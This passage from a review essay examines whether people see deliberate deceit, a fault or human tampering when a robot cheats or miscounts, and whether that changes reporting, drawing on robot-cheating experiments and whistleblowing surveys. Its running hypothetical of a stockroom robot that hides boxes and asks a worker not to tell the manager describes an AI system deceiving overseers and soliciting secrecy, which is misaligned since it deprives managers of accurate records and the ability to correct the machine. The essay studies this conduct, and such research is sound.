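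The survey doesn't show how often people would suspect a malfunction. Participants read that the care robot knows about the death and that the housekeeper has been recording, which rules out an innocent error. The survey therefore supports the third-party explanation in one kind of case, while the driving study remains the main experimental evidence for the malfunction explanation. Both studies collected ratings and opinions, and neither measured whether anyone would report the robot.

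### Lying the way a puppet lies

The shop story included a plain statement that the robot has no feelings, but 44 of its readers justified the complaint by citing the robot's wish to bond with its colleagues, and one wrote that it was acting "in order to fit in". *Mental state attribution to educational robots* (2023), a study with primary school children, describes a general pattern in which many people believe robots have no minds, yet people frequently talk about robots and interact with them as if they did.

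Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, compare social robots with puppets. A puppet is made of wood and cloth, but it also depicts a character, such as a dishonest servant. The audience follows the servant's schemes without forgetting that it is watching a puppet. Clark and Fischer argue that people similarly know a social robot is a machine, but treat it as depicting a character, such as a tutor or a receptionist, and join in the pretence that this character is teaching or greeting them.

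If that is right, "it lied" may be a true remark about a character, as in the view Datteri calls fictionalism. People who watch *Othello* agree that Iago intends to deceive Othello, but they don't think the actor playing Iago has deceived the actor playing Othello, and they don't report him to the police. Someone could likewise sincerely say that a robot lied while believing that the machine is faulty or that its owner is dishonest.

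Experiments with written stories can't test this idea. Kneer's readers judged the lying robot receptionist much like the human one, but both were characters in a story. Readers can say that the robot Ken meant to deceive the guest without holding any view about real robots, just as they can say it of the human Ken without believing he exists.

Cameron and colleagues, who proposed the social triad model, extend the puppet comparison to the puppeteer. They argue that a meeting between a person and a robot also involves a deployer, whoever the person believes is responsible for the situation, such as a researcher or the manager who brought the robot into the workplace. The deployer need not control the robot directly or have programmed it. Users may judge the deployer by how the robot behaves, and may say they mistrust the robot when they mistrust the deployer. For example, a stockroom worker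 who calls the robot a liar could be complaining about the firm that installed it.

This is also a reason to be careful with laboratory results. Cameron and colleagues point out that research participants usually trust the deployer, who has promised not to harm them and lets them leave whenever they like. They can safely play along with a robot that apologises or boasts. Staff who already distrust their managers may be less willing to play along, and quicker to suspect those managers of arranging a false count.

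### The case for literal belief

The psychologists Malle and Zhao (2023) reply that Clark and Fischer confuse the philosophical claim that robots are mere depictions of social agents with the psychological claim that people think of them as depictions. The first could be true even if the second is false. A small child may think that a puppet is alive, and an adult could be equally mistaken about a robot.

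Much research suggests that people explain robot behaviour with the same concepts they use for human behaviour. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* reviews studies in which people did this and implicitly saw robots as pursuing goals. In one of these studies, participants received clear information about how a robot made its decisions and still attributed the outcomes to the robot's thinking. This finding challenges the view that people stop talking about a robot's mind once they understand how it works. A defender of the depiction account can answer that these people were describing the character's thinking. But if every remark about a robot's mind can be read this way, no such remark could ever be evidence against the account.

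The live experiments are harder to reconcile with this view. The card players lost their winnings, whereas a theatregoer loses nothing when Iago lies. The student who insisted that nobody had told Robovie to withhold the prize is especially hard to explain, because that student was denying there was a puppeteer. Still, this is one person's remark, and another student did wonder about Robovie's programmers, as we would expect from the comparison with puppets.

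Brain imaging has given mixed results. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, a review, describes an experiment in which brain areas associated with thinking about other minds responded to human partners but not to a robot or a computer program. Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond human-likeness*, scanned 42 people while they played games against a human, a humanoid robot, a more mechanical robot and an algorithm. The more human-like the opponent was, the more mind participants ascribed to it. An exploratory analysis suggested that how social the opponent seemed mattered at least as much. Either account could explain this, because a more sociable robot might convince people that it has a mind, or might just engage them more, as a better puppet would.

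### Questions that could tell them apart

Asking people whether they were pretending may not work. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, argues that people may have little or no insight into whether they construe a robot as a depiction, so their reports could be incomplete or wrong. Hortensius and Wiese (2023) similarly argue for studying behaviour and the brain as well as what people say. People may also hold a belief about a robot without voicing it. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) gives the example of an imagined observer, John, who can attribute a mental state to a robot while standing quiet and still.

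Asking people to bet money on their predictions would reveal more. Suppose the stockroom's owner offers the worker a bet on whether next week's count will be right. In one version, an engineer has replaced the scanner. In another, the owner has locked the suspected colleague out of the software. In a third, the only change is that a camera now checks every delivery, and the robot has been told so. If the worker believes there is a fault, she should bet on an accurate count after the scanner is replaced. If she suspects her colleague, she should bet on one after the lockout. If she thinks the robot has its own reason to hide boxes, she should trust neither remedy, but might expect an accurate count while the camera is on.

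Such bets would separate a faulty robot, a misused robot and a scheming one. They would not fully separate a worker who literally believes that the robot schemes from one who finds it useful to reason as if it did, since both would bet the same way. To tell these two apart, a researcher could ask about the robot outside the scene in which it seems to lie, such as whether it still wants the boxes while it is charging overnight in an empty building, or whether it would be the same liar if its software ran on a laptop. Someone who takes the robot for a depiction should find these questions odd, just as it is odd to ask what Iago does during the interval, while someone who believes that the robot has wants should be able to answer, even if she has to guess.

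Giving people a reason to speak literally would also help. A researcher could record what a worker says in front of the robot, then ask her to fill in an incident form for an engineer who will decide what to fix. If she calls the robot a liar aloud but writes "count short by four, check scanner" on the form, she probably did not mean the accusation literally. If she also writes on the form that the robot hid the boxes on purpose, she has made the claim where a misunderstanding would waste somebody's time and money. Leaving the accusation off the form is harder to interpret, because she might believe it but fear that the engineer would laugh.

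## Which signals make a robot's behaviour look deliberate

In *No Fair!!* (2010), Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati had 73 university students play rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot modelled on an infant. When Nico took a false win, some students accused it of cheating and others blamed a fault. Their reaction depended largely on whether Nico had only announced the win or had also moved its hand. This difference is hard to explain if people see deceit in every false move by a robot, or a fault behind every one.

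### A false result and a changed hand

Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describe three versions of the game, each lasting 20 rounds. In the first, the robot, Nico, played fairly. In the second, it declared itself the winner of three rounds it had lost or tied. In the third, it did the same but also changed its hand to the winning symbol. One of the researchers operated the robot.

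Afterwards the researchers asked the students whether anything about Nico's behaviour seemed unusual. According to Esposito and colleagues, students who had only heard a false result more often put it down to a mistake, such as a classification error or a design flaw. Those who had seen the hand change typically called it cheating and said the robot wanted to win and had planned how to do so. They also described Nico with more active verbs, which the researchers took as a sign that these students credited it with a will. Neither Hart nor Esposito and colleagues give the number of students who chose each explanation, so the size of the difference is unclear from their accounts.

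In both versions the errors always favoured Nico, which should have looked suspicious. Suppose an error occurs in a random round and every symbol is equally likely. Nico has already won a third of such rounds. In the rest, it could announce two wrong results, only one of which is a win. A random misreading therefore has a one in three chance of giving Nico a false win, and three misreadings have a one in 27 chance of all doing so. The odds are the same for a random change of hand, because when Nico has lost or tied, only one of the two other symbols would win. Under these assumptions, random error explains three false announcements no better than three changed hands.

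The students probably judged the false announcement and the changed hand differently because a fault explains the first much more easily. A camera that mistakes a fist for an open hand fully explains a false result, but it is harder to think of a fault that makes a robot's fingers move again just after its opponent has shown a symbol. Nico also had to read the student's hand correctly to pick the winning symbol on purpose, so the changed hand suggested that it knew it had lost, whereas it could have announced a false result without knowing that.

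### Cheating to win and cheating to lose

*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2015 experiment in which Litoiu and colleagues had a robot cheat at rock-paper-scissors to win, to lose, or to tie from either a winning or a losing position. Players were most likely to treat the robot as an agent when it cheated to win. Cheating to turn a loss into a tie had less effect, although it also helps the robot. Odd behaviour alone doesn't seem to explain these results, because cheating to lose is just as odd but gives players no obvious motive.

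Cheating is also rude, and the rudeness alone might make a robot seem more like a person. Yasuda and colleagues tested this with 80 people, who each played 30 rounds against Nao, a small humanoid robot. With a quarter of the players, the robot changed its hand and claimed the win the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20. With other players, it responded to those losses by swearing, saying "you still suck at this game", or stretching its hand.

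Players who saw the robot stretch used 6.5 per cent of their words in those two rounds, close to the 7 per cent or so expected if they had talked evenly throughout the game. The share was 10 per cent after swearing, 15 per cent after an insult and 35 per cent after cheating, though the difference between insults and cheating was not quite significant. Swearing and insults more often amused players, while cheating more often left them angry, confused or surprised.

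In the questionnaire after the game, the cheated players credited the robot with beliefs, intentions or desires more often than the stretching group did. They did not do so significantly more often than players the robot had sworn at or insulted, but with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The scoring may also have favoured the cheating condition, because coders counted remarks such as "The robot rigged the game in his own favor" as attributions of intention, and nobody would write that about a robot that had only sworn.

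These players had all lost rounds to the robot. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) studied onlookers, who are more like the stockroom worker. They showed online viewers two videos of Battleship, a game in which each player guesses where the other has hidden ships, and analysed answers from 179 people. One player, Kevin, was a human for some viewers and a Nao robot for others. Kevin followed the rules in one video, but in the other he moved a ship to avoid a hit and called the shot a miss.

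When the robot cheated, viewers' trust in it fell from 5.6 to 2.4 out of 7, but their ratings of its intentionality hardly changed, rising from 4.9 to 5.3. The human's intentionality ratings rose more, from 5.0 to 5.8. The difference between the two increases wasn't quite significant (p = .09), so it is weak evidence that onlookers excuse robots more readily than people. Ullman and colleagues also acknowledge that the question may have confused viewers. It asked them to rate the player's "intentionality" as a trait, alongside cleverness and honesty, and an honest player also chooses shots on purpose.

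### What "don't tell" adds

Nico's words did less than its hand to convince students that it was cheating, but a robot with a bad camera would also say "I win" after misreading a round. That result is a weak reason for the worker to dismiss "Don't tell the manager," because a bad camera doesn't explain a request for silence.

Taken at face value, the request implies that the speaker knows there is something to tell and wants to control what the manager learns. It may also imply that the speaker expects the manager to disapprove, though people also keep birthday presents secret. A robot that seems to manage other people's beliefs may look more like it has a mind. Gray and Breazeal (2015) found that people who played a competitive game were more willing to attribute mental states to a robot that could manipulate the mental states of others.

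How far the request should change the worker's mind depends on how often robots say such things for other reasons. Suppose that, before the robot speaks, she puts the chance that it undercounted on purpose at 20 per cent. Suppose also that a robot asks for silence in 30 per cent of deliberate cases, and in 1 per cent of all other cases because of some glitch. These figures are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. Out of 1,000 short counts, 200 would be deliberate, and 60 of those would come with a request. The other 800 would produce only 8. Once she hears the request, she should put the chance of deliberate undercounting at 60 out of 68, or 88 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

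(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80) ≈ 0.88

Now suppose the manufacturer has supplied the robot with jokes, including several about not telling the boss, so that 10 per cent of the 800 other short counts come with such a remark. Those cases then produce 80 requests instead of 8, and the 60 requests that accompany deliberate undercounts make up only 43 per cent of the total of 140. A worker who hears the same words should now think it slightly more likely than not that the undercount was unintended.

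She learns much less if the robot says nothing. With the original figures, 932 of the 1,000 short counts would come without a request, and 140 of those would be deliberate. Her estimate would fall only from 20 to 15 per cent, because most robots that undercount on purpose would also say nothing.

So far, the "other" cases have included both faults and tampering by a person. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 short counts come from a colleague who has altered the software, and that he also makes the robot ask for silence 30 per cent of the time. Then 60 requests would come from robots that undercount on purpose, 30 from robots he has altered and 7 from the remaining 700 cases, which are faults. The chance of a fault is now only 7 per cent, but the robot is still twice as likely as the colleague to be the deceiver, as it was before the request. The request is therefore good evidence against a fault,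 but on these figures it is no evidence about which of them is deceiving the manager. A worker who was sure from the start that robots cannot scheme should now suspect her colleague.

The wording and timing of the remark matter too. "Don't tell the manager about the four boxes" is unlikely to be a stock joke, because it gives the correct number of boxes. A request the robot makes just as the worker looks from the boxes to the screen also looks more deliberate than one it makes at the end of every shift.

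People may not reason like this, and there is little direct evidence either way. None of the 16 experiments that Esposito and colleagues reviewed had a robot ask for silence. The closest is probably a 2017 study by Wijnen, Coenen and Grzyb, in which a robot denied its own mistake and blamed the person working with it. The 14 participants then entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game and rated it less trustworthy, kind and responsible, but no less intelligent. The researchers did not measure whether participants thought the robot knew who was at fault.

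A better test would keep the short count fixed and vary only what the robot says next. It could say nothing, tell a joke about the boss, make an unrelated request or ask the witness not to tell. The researchers would ask every witness what caused the short count, whether or not they meant to keep the secret. If the joke raised as much suspicion as the request not to tell, people would be reacting to the mention of secrecy without considering what else might have led the robot to say those words.

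### A gift without a reason

A robot can also arouse suspicion by being too generous. In earlier experiments by Vonasch and colleagues, a person offered others either a cookie alone or a cookie plus $2 for eating it. Adding the money lowered acceptance from 39.4 to 20.5 per cent in person and from 55.2 to 34.6 per cent online.

Vonasch and colleagues explain this with "phantom costs", the hidden drawbacks people imagine in an offer that seems too good. People expect others to look after their own interests, so when someone plainly doesn't and gives no sufficient reason, they look for a hidden one, such as that the cookie on offer is poisoned.

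Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) tried the same offers with a robot in *Too good to be true*. Online, 481 people saw a picture of the human or robot making the offer, while other participants met one in person. In both settings, adding money made people less likely to accept the offer, whether it came from the robot or the human. People still accepted the robot's offers more often than the human's.

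In the in-person version, suspicious people gave up a cookie and two dollars, so their refusals are better evidence of suspicion than a questionnaire answer. But the refusals don't show whose intentions worried them. Someone must have supplied the robot with the cookie and the money, and people might reasonably have wondered about that person. They might also have left the money alone because they thought the robot was offering it by mistake. Lebrun and colleagues conclude that people treat robots as social agents with hidden intentions, but the refusals fit suspicion of a third party almost as well.

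Nico looked more deliberate when it visibly gained, while the cookie robot made people suspicious by giving something away. Both results make sense if people expect an agent to act in its own interest. A robot that cheats to win has an obvious motive, but people have to guess why one would pay someone to eat a cookie. By the same reasoning, a stockroom robot that offered the worker $2 to take her break during a delivery would make her wonder why, even before she saw a wrong count.

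### Feints and dodges

Turkish ice cream sellers are known for teasing customers by holding out a cone and whisking it away. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that does something similar with an imitation cone on a long rod. A sensor tracked the customer's hand, and the arm bounced the cone aside, twisted it away or swung it in a large arc as the hand approached. Ninety people rated both this routine and a plain handover. The researchers had told them the study was about a robot handing things over and had not mentioned tricks.

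People rated the teasing robot as far more deceptive, with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.52, where 0.14 counts as large. They also enjoyed the teasing more (0.45) and found it more engaging (0.42). However, they had less trust in the robot's reliability (0.50), transparency (0.36), benevolence (0.27) and ethics (0.15), and they felt less safe (0.50). A routine four times as long made no significant difference to any of these ratings.

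The cone moved in response to the person's hand, much as Nico's fingers seemed to respond to the opponent's symbol, which makes a fault less plausible. However, Kim and colleagues asked whether the robot was deceptive, not whether it meant to deceive. Someone who thought the arm was badly calibrated could also have called it unreliable and unsafe. People enjoyed the teasing, which suggests that many recognised it as a game, and the comparatively small effect on ethics suggests that they doubted the robot's predictability more than its morals. A robot may therefore look deliberate without giving people a reason to complain about it.

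Other researchers studying deceptive movement asked people more directly about the robot's aims. According to Esposito and colleagues, de Oliveira and colleagues had 78 people play against a robot and rate the statement "The robot wanted to win". Players saw the robot as more rational when it took misleading paths. Dragan and colleagues found that 12 people rated a robot as more of an adversary after it feigned a move towards one target and went for another. People who repeatedly saw an exaggerated feint learned to see through it, but strategies that mixed honest and misleading movements kept them guessing for longer.

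Surprise can also make people feel that a robot has outwitted them. In Terada and Ito's 2010 study, a robot moved slowly at first and then suddenly much faster, which made the 20 participants feel more outwitted. They also found its movements less predictable, but a broken robot's movements are less predictable too. A feint, unlike a twitch, seems to gain the robot something. The worker would have more reason to suspect a robot that carried a box towards the shelf and turned aside once she looked away than one whose arm jerked at random.

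### Signs of nerves

In *RoboLeaks* (2025), Esposito, Rossi and colleagues proposed giving lying robots the involuntary-looking signs that people associate with human liars. In their planned experiment, a robot with a projected animated face would help a student play Mastermind, a code-breaking game, and would praise bad guesses as well as good ones. One version would give the false praise calmly, while another would widen its eyes, blink 50 per cent more often, raise its pitch slightly, pause for up to half a second and stumble over words. The researchers predict that students will attribute more intentionality to the nervous robot, but the paper reports no results.

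Earlier research partly supports the prediction. Esposito and colleagues cite work in which people inferred that a robot had its own desires or plans when it seemed to let slip a brief glance at an object of interest. A glance is hard to explain as a fault if it lands on exactly the thing the robot has a reason to hide. A stockroom robot would give itself away this way if it looked towards the four missing boxes before announcing thirty-six.

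Pauses and stumbles are more ambiguous, because a slow processor or faulty speech software could also cause them. In a 2021 experiment by Moon, Choi and Kwak, a robot said "I am okay" in a sad voice or "I am not okay" in a cheerful one, and the 48 participants could donate to it. The researchers found that some non-verbal cues looked like signs of malfunction, which slightly reduced donations. A robot that stammers while giving praise might also seem broken, contrary to what the proposal predicts.

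Such signs are unreliable evidence of lying even in humans. *RoboLeaks* cites an analysis by Levine in which only a higher voice and wider pupils were particularly reliable indicators. But a witness may still take a sign for nerves even if real liars rarely show it, and her interpretation is what matters here. She also needs to know how the robot usually behaves, so the planned experiment lets students get used to a neutral robot first. A worker who has heard the stockroom robot announce hundreds of correct counts would have a similar basis for comparison, and could notice that it hesitates only when the count is short.

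### How often researchers ask about intent

The review by Esposito and colleagues covers 16 experiments with 2,663 participants in total. Eight measured trust, and eight measured whether people perceived deception. Only three are listed as measuring whether people attributed a theory of mind to the robot, which here means treating it as having its own aims and plans. These are the studies of Nico, of the robot that feigned its target, and of the robot that people might think "wanted to win". The donation experiment is arguably a fourth, because Moon and colleagues tested whether perceived intentionality explained why some cues raised more money than others.

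The three listed studies also measured slightly different things. One counted active verbs, one used ratings of the robot as an adversary, and one used a question about wanting to win. An honest chess player is also an adversary who wants to win. None of the studies measured whether people thought the robot meant to make someone believe something false.

The review probably understates the amount of evidence, because its search used the word "deception" and it included only studies that explicitly described a robot's behaviour as deceptive. Its 16 studies do not include the experiment by Yasuda and colleagues, who wrote about cheating and broken social norms, or the Battleship videos, whose viewers were only onlookers.

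Whether people feel deceived by a robot is a risky measure of whether they think it meant to deceive them. In one reviewed experiment, Vázquez and colleagues had 24 students play a whack-a-mole game in which a robot announced the winners. In one mode, the robot secretly adjusted the results so that everyone won about equally often. Students who were more suspicious after playing in this mode also agreed more strongly that the robot was malfunctioning.

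## The view that seeing intent makes people report more

If the worker decides that the robot hid the four boxes on purpose, she may blame it, and people who blame someone usually want them stopped or punished. She also seems to have less to fear than if she were accusing a colleague, because a robot can't turn the rest of the staff against her. On this view, she is more likely than a worker who suspects a dirty lens to go to the manager. Researchers have tested whether seeing bad intent in a robot leads people to blame it, but most of the evidence on reporting comes from people who reported other people.

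### The robot that polluted the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked what makes people blame a robot. Their 513 participants, recruited in the United States through Mechanical Turk, read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields. To increase the yield, Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In half the versions a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, while in the rest heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

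Whether Jarvis polluted knowingly affected readers' judgements far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. After setting aside variation due to the other factors, knowledge accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame, and the type of agent for about 4 per cent. For wrongness, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Readers thought it wrong to pollute knowingly whoever did it, though they blamed the robot somewhat less.

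Jarvis's goal was a bigger harvest, so he could know that pollution would be a side effect without intending it. Participants were more inclined to think that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater if he knew he would, but even then, on average, they disagreed that he wanted to. Stuart and Kneer also asked whether Jarvis polluted intentionally, but their published results don't include the answers. In a case of deceit, though, knowledge is stronger evidence of intent. If a robot has registered forty boxes and enters thirty-six, it is hard to see the false number as a side effect.

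One result fits the view less well. When people fell ill, readers blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the company. They also blamed the robot less than when rain prevented the harm, though that difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't (p = .078). Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation is that real harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, a worker who finds that the boxes have gone for good might blame the robot less than one who catches the error in time. She might still go to the manager, but to say that she suspects a person.

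### From blame to wanting something done

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the small literature on whether people want to punish artificial intelligence. In studies by Lima and colleagues, participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. But they doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence, and thought it could only reform the system, much as corrective feedback does. People with these doubts may still report a robot, because a witness who wants it corrected usually has to tell someone who can correct it.

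Some people will even pay to punish a machine. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer program split a shared fund unfairly. Participants who discovered its "deceit" were willing to give up some of their own money so that the computer got less too, though they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. But the computer had treated these participants unfairly themselves, and they could punish it directly, without reporting it to anyone.

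Researchers don't always measure blame separately from the wish to punish. Ungless and colleagues point out that Waytz and colleagues measured blame for an accident partly by asking whether the engineer deserved to be punished, the company to be fined and the self-driving car to be destroyed. Any link between scores on such a scale and the wish to punish is partly due to these questions.

Research on discrimination suggests how people react when they see no motive. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does, perhaps because they think an algorithm has no prejudice to act on. In one of the experiments behind this finding, participants were more outraged at a hiring algorithm if its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices. Bigman, in *Algorithmic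 Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, reports that people were also less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm, rather than a human, had discriminated. Bigman conjectures that this could weaken collective action against discrimination, which would be a kind of under-reporting.

People affected by a decision may be forgiving too. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people react less negatively to an unfavourable decision when it comes from an AI rather than a human, because they think the AI is fairer. Someone who assumes a machine is impartial has little reason to complain about it, but signs that it cheated on purpose should weaken that assumption. This supports the idea that a visible motive makes people angrier, though in the hiring example the motive belonged to the programmers.

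### What predicts that people report one another

The best evidence about actual reporting comes from workplaces rather than laboratories. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. In the previous year, 3,770 of them had seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in their agency. The analysis compared 1,764 who had reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who had not reported it at all. Most of the others were left out because they had told only friends, family, co-workers or an unspecified person.

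Concern for others, measured by statements such as being willing to stand up for other people's rights despite ridicule, was the strongest of the 14 predictors. Each extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, so one point would raise the reporting rate in this group from 57 to 64 per cent. Employees who worried more that a matter might not be serious enough, or that they might lack proof, were less likely to have reported. One extra point of doubt, on a four-point scale, would lower the rate from 57 to 53 per cent. Employees who were more loyal to the organisation were also less likely to have reported. Adding how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost improved the predictions further.

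Employees answered these questions after deciding whether to report, so some may have described their values in a way that justified what they had done. Dungan and colleagues therefore asked another 150 workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing. Concern for others again predicted more whistleblowing, but these workers only said what they would do. Better evidence of cause and effect comes from an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which leading people to value fairness over loyalty increased actual whistleblowing in an online marketplace. However, reviews of older research found no consistent relation between personal morals and whistleblowing.

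None of this evidence measures perceived intent. Concern for others is a trait of the witness, and she could have it whether she suspects the robot of lying or of having a dirty lens. About 60 per cent of the wrongdoing that federal employees saw was waste, such as badly managed programmes, and only 4 per cent was theft of funds or property. Waste can happen without anyone intending it, and people evidently report it anyway. Perceived intent could still increase reporting by making a matter seem more serious. For example, the worker might reason that a dirty lens will lose a few boxes until someone wipes it, while a robot that hides boxes on purpose will keep doing so and may get better at it.

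The argument also depends on people reporting more freely when the wrongdoer can't retaliate. In the survey, fear of reprisal predicted what employees said they would do about future wrongdoing, but not whether those who had seen wrongdoing had reported it. Employees who attached more importance to anonymity and protection did report less, so the risk of reprisal may still matter. But most of the reprisals in the survey concerned promotions, appraisals and favours, which managers would still control if the wrongdoer were a robot. The manager who bought the robot may also be unhappy to hear that it lies.

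Doubts showed the reverse pattern, predicting whether employees had reported wrongdoing but not whether they said they would report it. A vignette study about a lying robot could therefore exaggerate the importance of fear and miss the importance of proof.

Even if perceived intent does lead to reporting through moral judgement, the overall effect may be small. Knowledge accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in wrongness in the groundwater story, which corresponds to a correlation of about .43. Fischer and Gollwitzer found a correlation of .20 between judging the hospital's practice wrong and choosing to disclose it. If both figures applied to robots, and knowledge affected reporting only by making the act seem more wrong, the correlation between knowledge and reporting would be

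0.43 × 0.20 ≈ 0.09.

An experiment would need about 1,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that small. The effect could be larger if seeing intent also leads people to report for other reasons, such as fear of what the robot will do next.

### Paying to flag an instruction

*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people will pay to expose wrongdoing that involves a machine. It builds on *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which found that people asked for more cheating when they could get a machine to cheat without giving it precise instructions. In the 2026 experiment, 600 people, called principals, instructed either a human or one of three large language models in a task that involved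 reporting die rolls. The principals chose how strongly this agent should put profit ahead of accuracy, and inaccurate reports could cost a charity money.

Another 300 people acted as observers. They could pay to flag a principal's instruction, which cancelled the principal's gain in favour of the charity. The more unethical the instruction, the more likely observers were to flag it, but whether the principal had given it to a human or an AI made no difference. Principals made more unethical requests of the AI agents, so observers flagged those instructions more often overall. In this experiment, the extra flagging fully offset the extra harm from delegating to AI.

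The wrongdoer here is the person who instructs the machine, so the result can't show whether people would pay to expose a robot that deceives for reasons of its own. It applies more directly to a worker who thinks her colleague has altered the stockroom software. If she behaves like these observers, she won't excuse him just because he used a robot instead of a human accomplice.

Even for human wrongdoers, the experiment only partly supports the idea that perceived intent increases reporting. A more unethical instruction revealed a worse motive, but it also put more of the charity's money at risk, and observers may have been responding to the larger amount. They could also read the principal's instruction, whereas the worker has to infer her colleague's intent from a short count. With 300 observers, Purcell and colleagues could also have missed a small difference between human and AI agents.

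The researchers also offered the observers the option of flagging, and a flag automatically took away the principal's gain. The worker, by contrast, would have to persuade the manager to act.

### A fault accuses nobody

Probably the best objection to this view is that a suspected fault could be easier to report than a suspected lie. A worker who suspects a fault may have less reason to speak up, but she also risks less by doing so. If she says the scanner seems to be skipping labels, nobody gets into trouble, and if she is wrong, a technician wastes ten minutes. If she says the robot is lying, people may laugh at her, and if she says a colleague made it lie, she may harm someone innocent.

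Research on human wrongdoing gives the objection some support. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on public administration, notes that officials may avoid risking long-standing work relationships, especially when they have only a suspicion. Federal employees also held back partly because of doubts about proof. The worker can prove that the count is short by pointing at the boxes, but she can't easily prove what the robot was trying to do. Seeing intent may give her more reason to report but also make her want better evidence first. If so, it would increase reporting mainly among witnesses who feel sure.

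However, she doesn't have to report everything she believes. "The log is four boxes short" is true whether she suspects a fault, a scheming robot or a thief, and it accuses nobody. The objection is therefore a better explanation of why people might avoid making accusations than of why they would say nothing. But a report worded this cautiously will probably lead the manager to send for a technician, and if the robot counts correctly while the technician watches, the matter may end there.

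Faults are also easy to ignore. The worker may correct the log by hand, assume someone else has mentioned the problem, or decide that four missing boxes aren't worth a conversation. If she thinks the robot hid them, she may decide they are worth mentioning. If four hundred boxes were missing, she would probably report a fault too, so seeing intent could add little. If this is right, intent should matter most when the loss is small and the evidence is good. Neither the OECD's remarks nor the federal survey compares faults with lies, so the support for the objection is as indirect as the support for the view.

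### Whom to tell

How the worker interprets the short count also affects whom she should tell. If she thinks the cause is a dirty lens, she can tell a technician, who can clean it. If the robot is deceiving people on its own, the manager needs to know that its records are unreliable, and a regulator may need to know if other warehouses use the same model. If someone programmed it to undercount, she would naturally tell the maker or the owner, unless she suspects them, because telling them would then only warn them.

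People often focus on the organisation behind a machine rather than the machine itself, as Rosero and colleagues' readers did when they named the owner of the house with the hidden camera. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes research on service mistakes that cost customers money. Participants held a robot less responsible than a human for such a mistake, but held the company more responsible when a robot made it. A customer who thinks this way would complain to the company even if she believed the robot had simply made an error.

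Employees seem to choose whom to tell partly based on what they know and think of their organisation. Of the 1,764 federal employees who reported wrongdoing, 1,405 used only internal channels, 272 used both internal and external channels, and 87 (5 per cent) used only external ones. Employees who thought their organisation was fair, or who had learned from it how to disclose wrongdoing, were more likely to use only internal channels. Concern for others and loyalty made no reliable difference to this choice. A worker who is convinced that the robot lies may therefore tell her supervisor, as she would about a broken scanner.

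A worker who thinks a robot meant to deceive her may not know where to report it. IZA World of Labor, which summarises employment research, lists unfamiliarity with the procedures and fear that nothing will happen among the reasons people don't blow the whistle. Both problems could be worse with a robot, since a firm's misconduct rules probably don't cover machines, and a maintenance form has no place to report deception.

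Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, consider how a government might encourage people to report breaches of AI regulations. They studied 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020, and recommend financial rewards, protection and a way to report anonymously. A whistleblower office would be useful to a worker who believed a robot's manufacturer had broken the rules. She would have less reason to contact it if she thought one robot had malfunctioned or become dishonest on its own.

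Researchers could easily mistake a change in whom people tell for a change in how much they report. In an invented example, 100 workers see a fault, and 60 tell only the technician while 10 tell only the manager. Another 100 see deliberate deceit, and 5 tell only the technician while 40 tell only the manager. A researcher who counted only reports to the manager would conclude that seeing deceit makes people four times as likely to report. Counting reports to either person would show that the number who told anyone fell from 70 to 45.

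## The view that a bond with the robot, or its request for silence, makes people report less

If the stockroom robot seems to have a mind, the worker can blame it for hiding the four boxes. On this view, the same impression can also make her less likely to report it, because she can grow fond of the robot, particularly if it has greeted her by name every morning for a year, and people hesitate to inform on someone they are fond of. If the robot says "Don't tell the manager," an innocent fault is less likely, but the robot is also asking for her loyalty, and she may give it.

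People sometimes feel that they owe a robot something. *Coding Manual for the "Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet Now!" Study* reports that most children thought of Robovie, the robot that withheld the students' prize, as a social being that could be their friend and that they would trust with their secrets. They also gave it some moral standing, for example by objecting that putting it in a closet was wrong.

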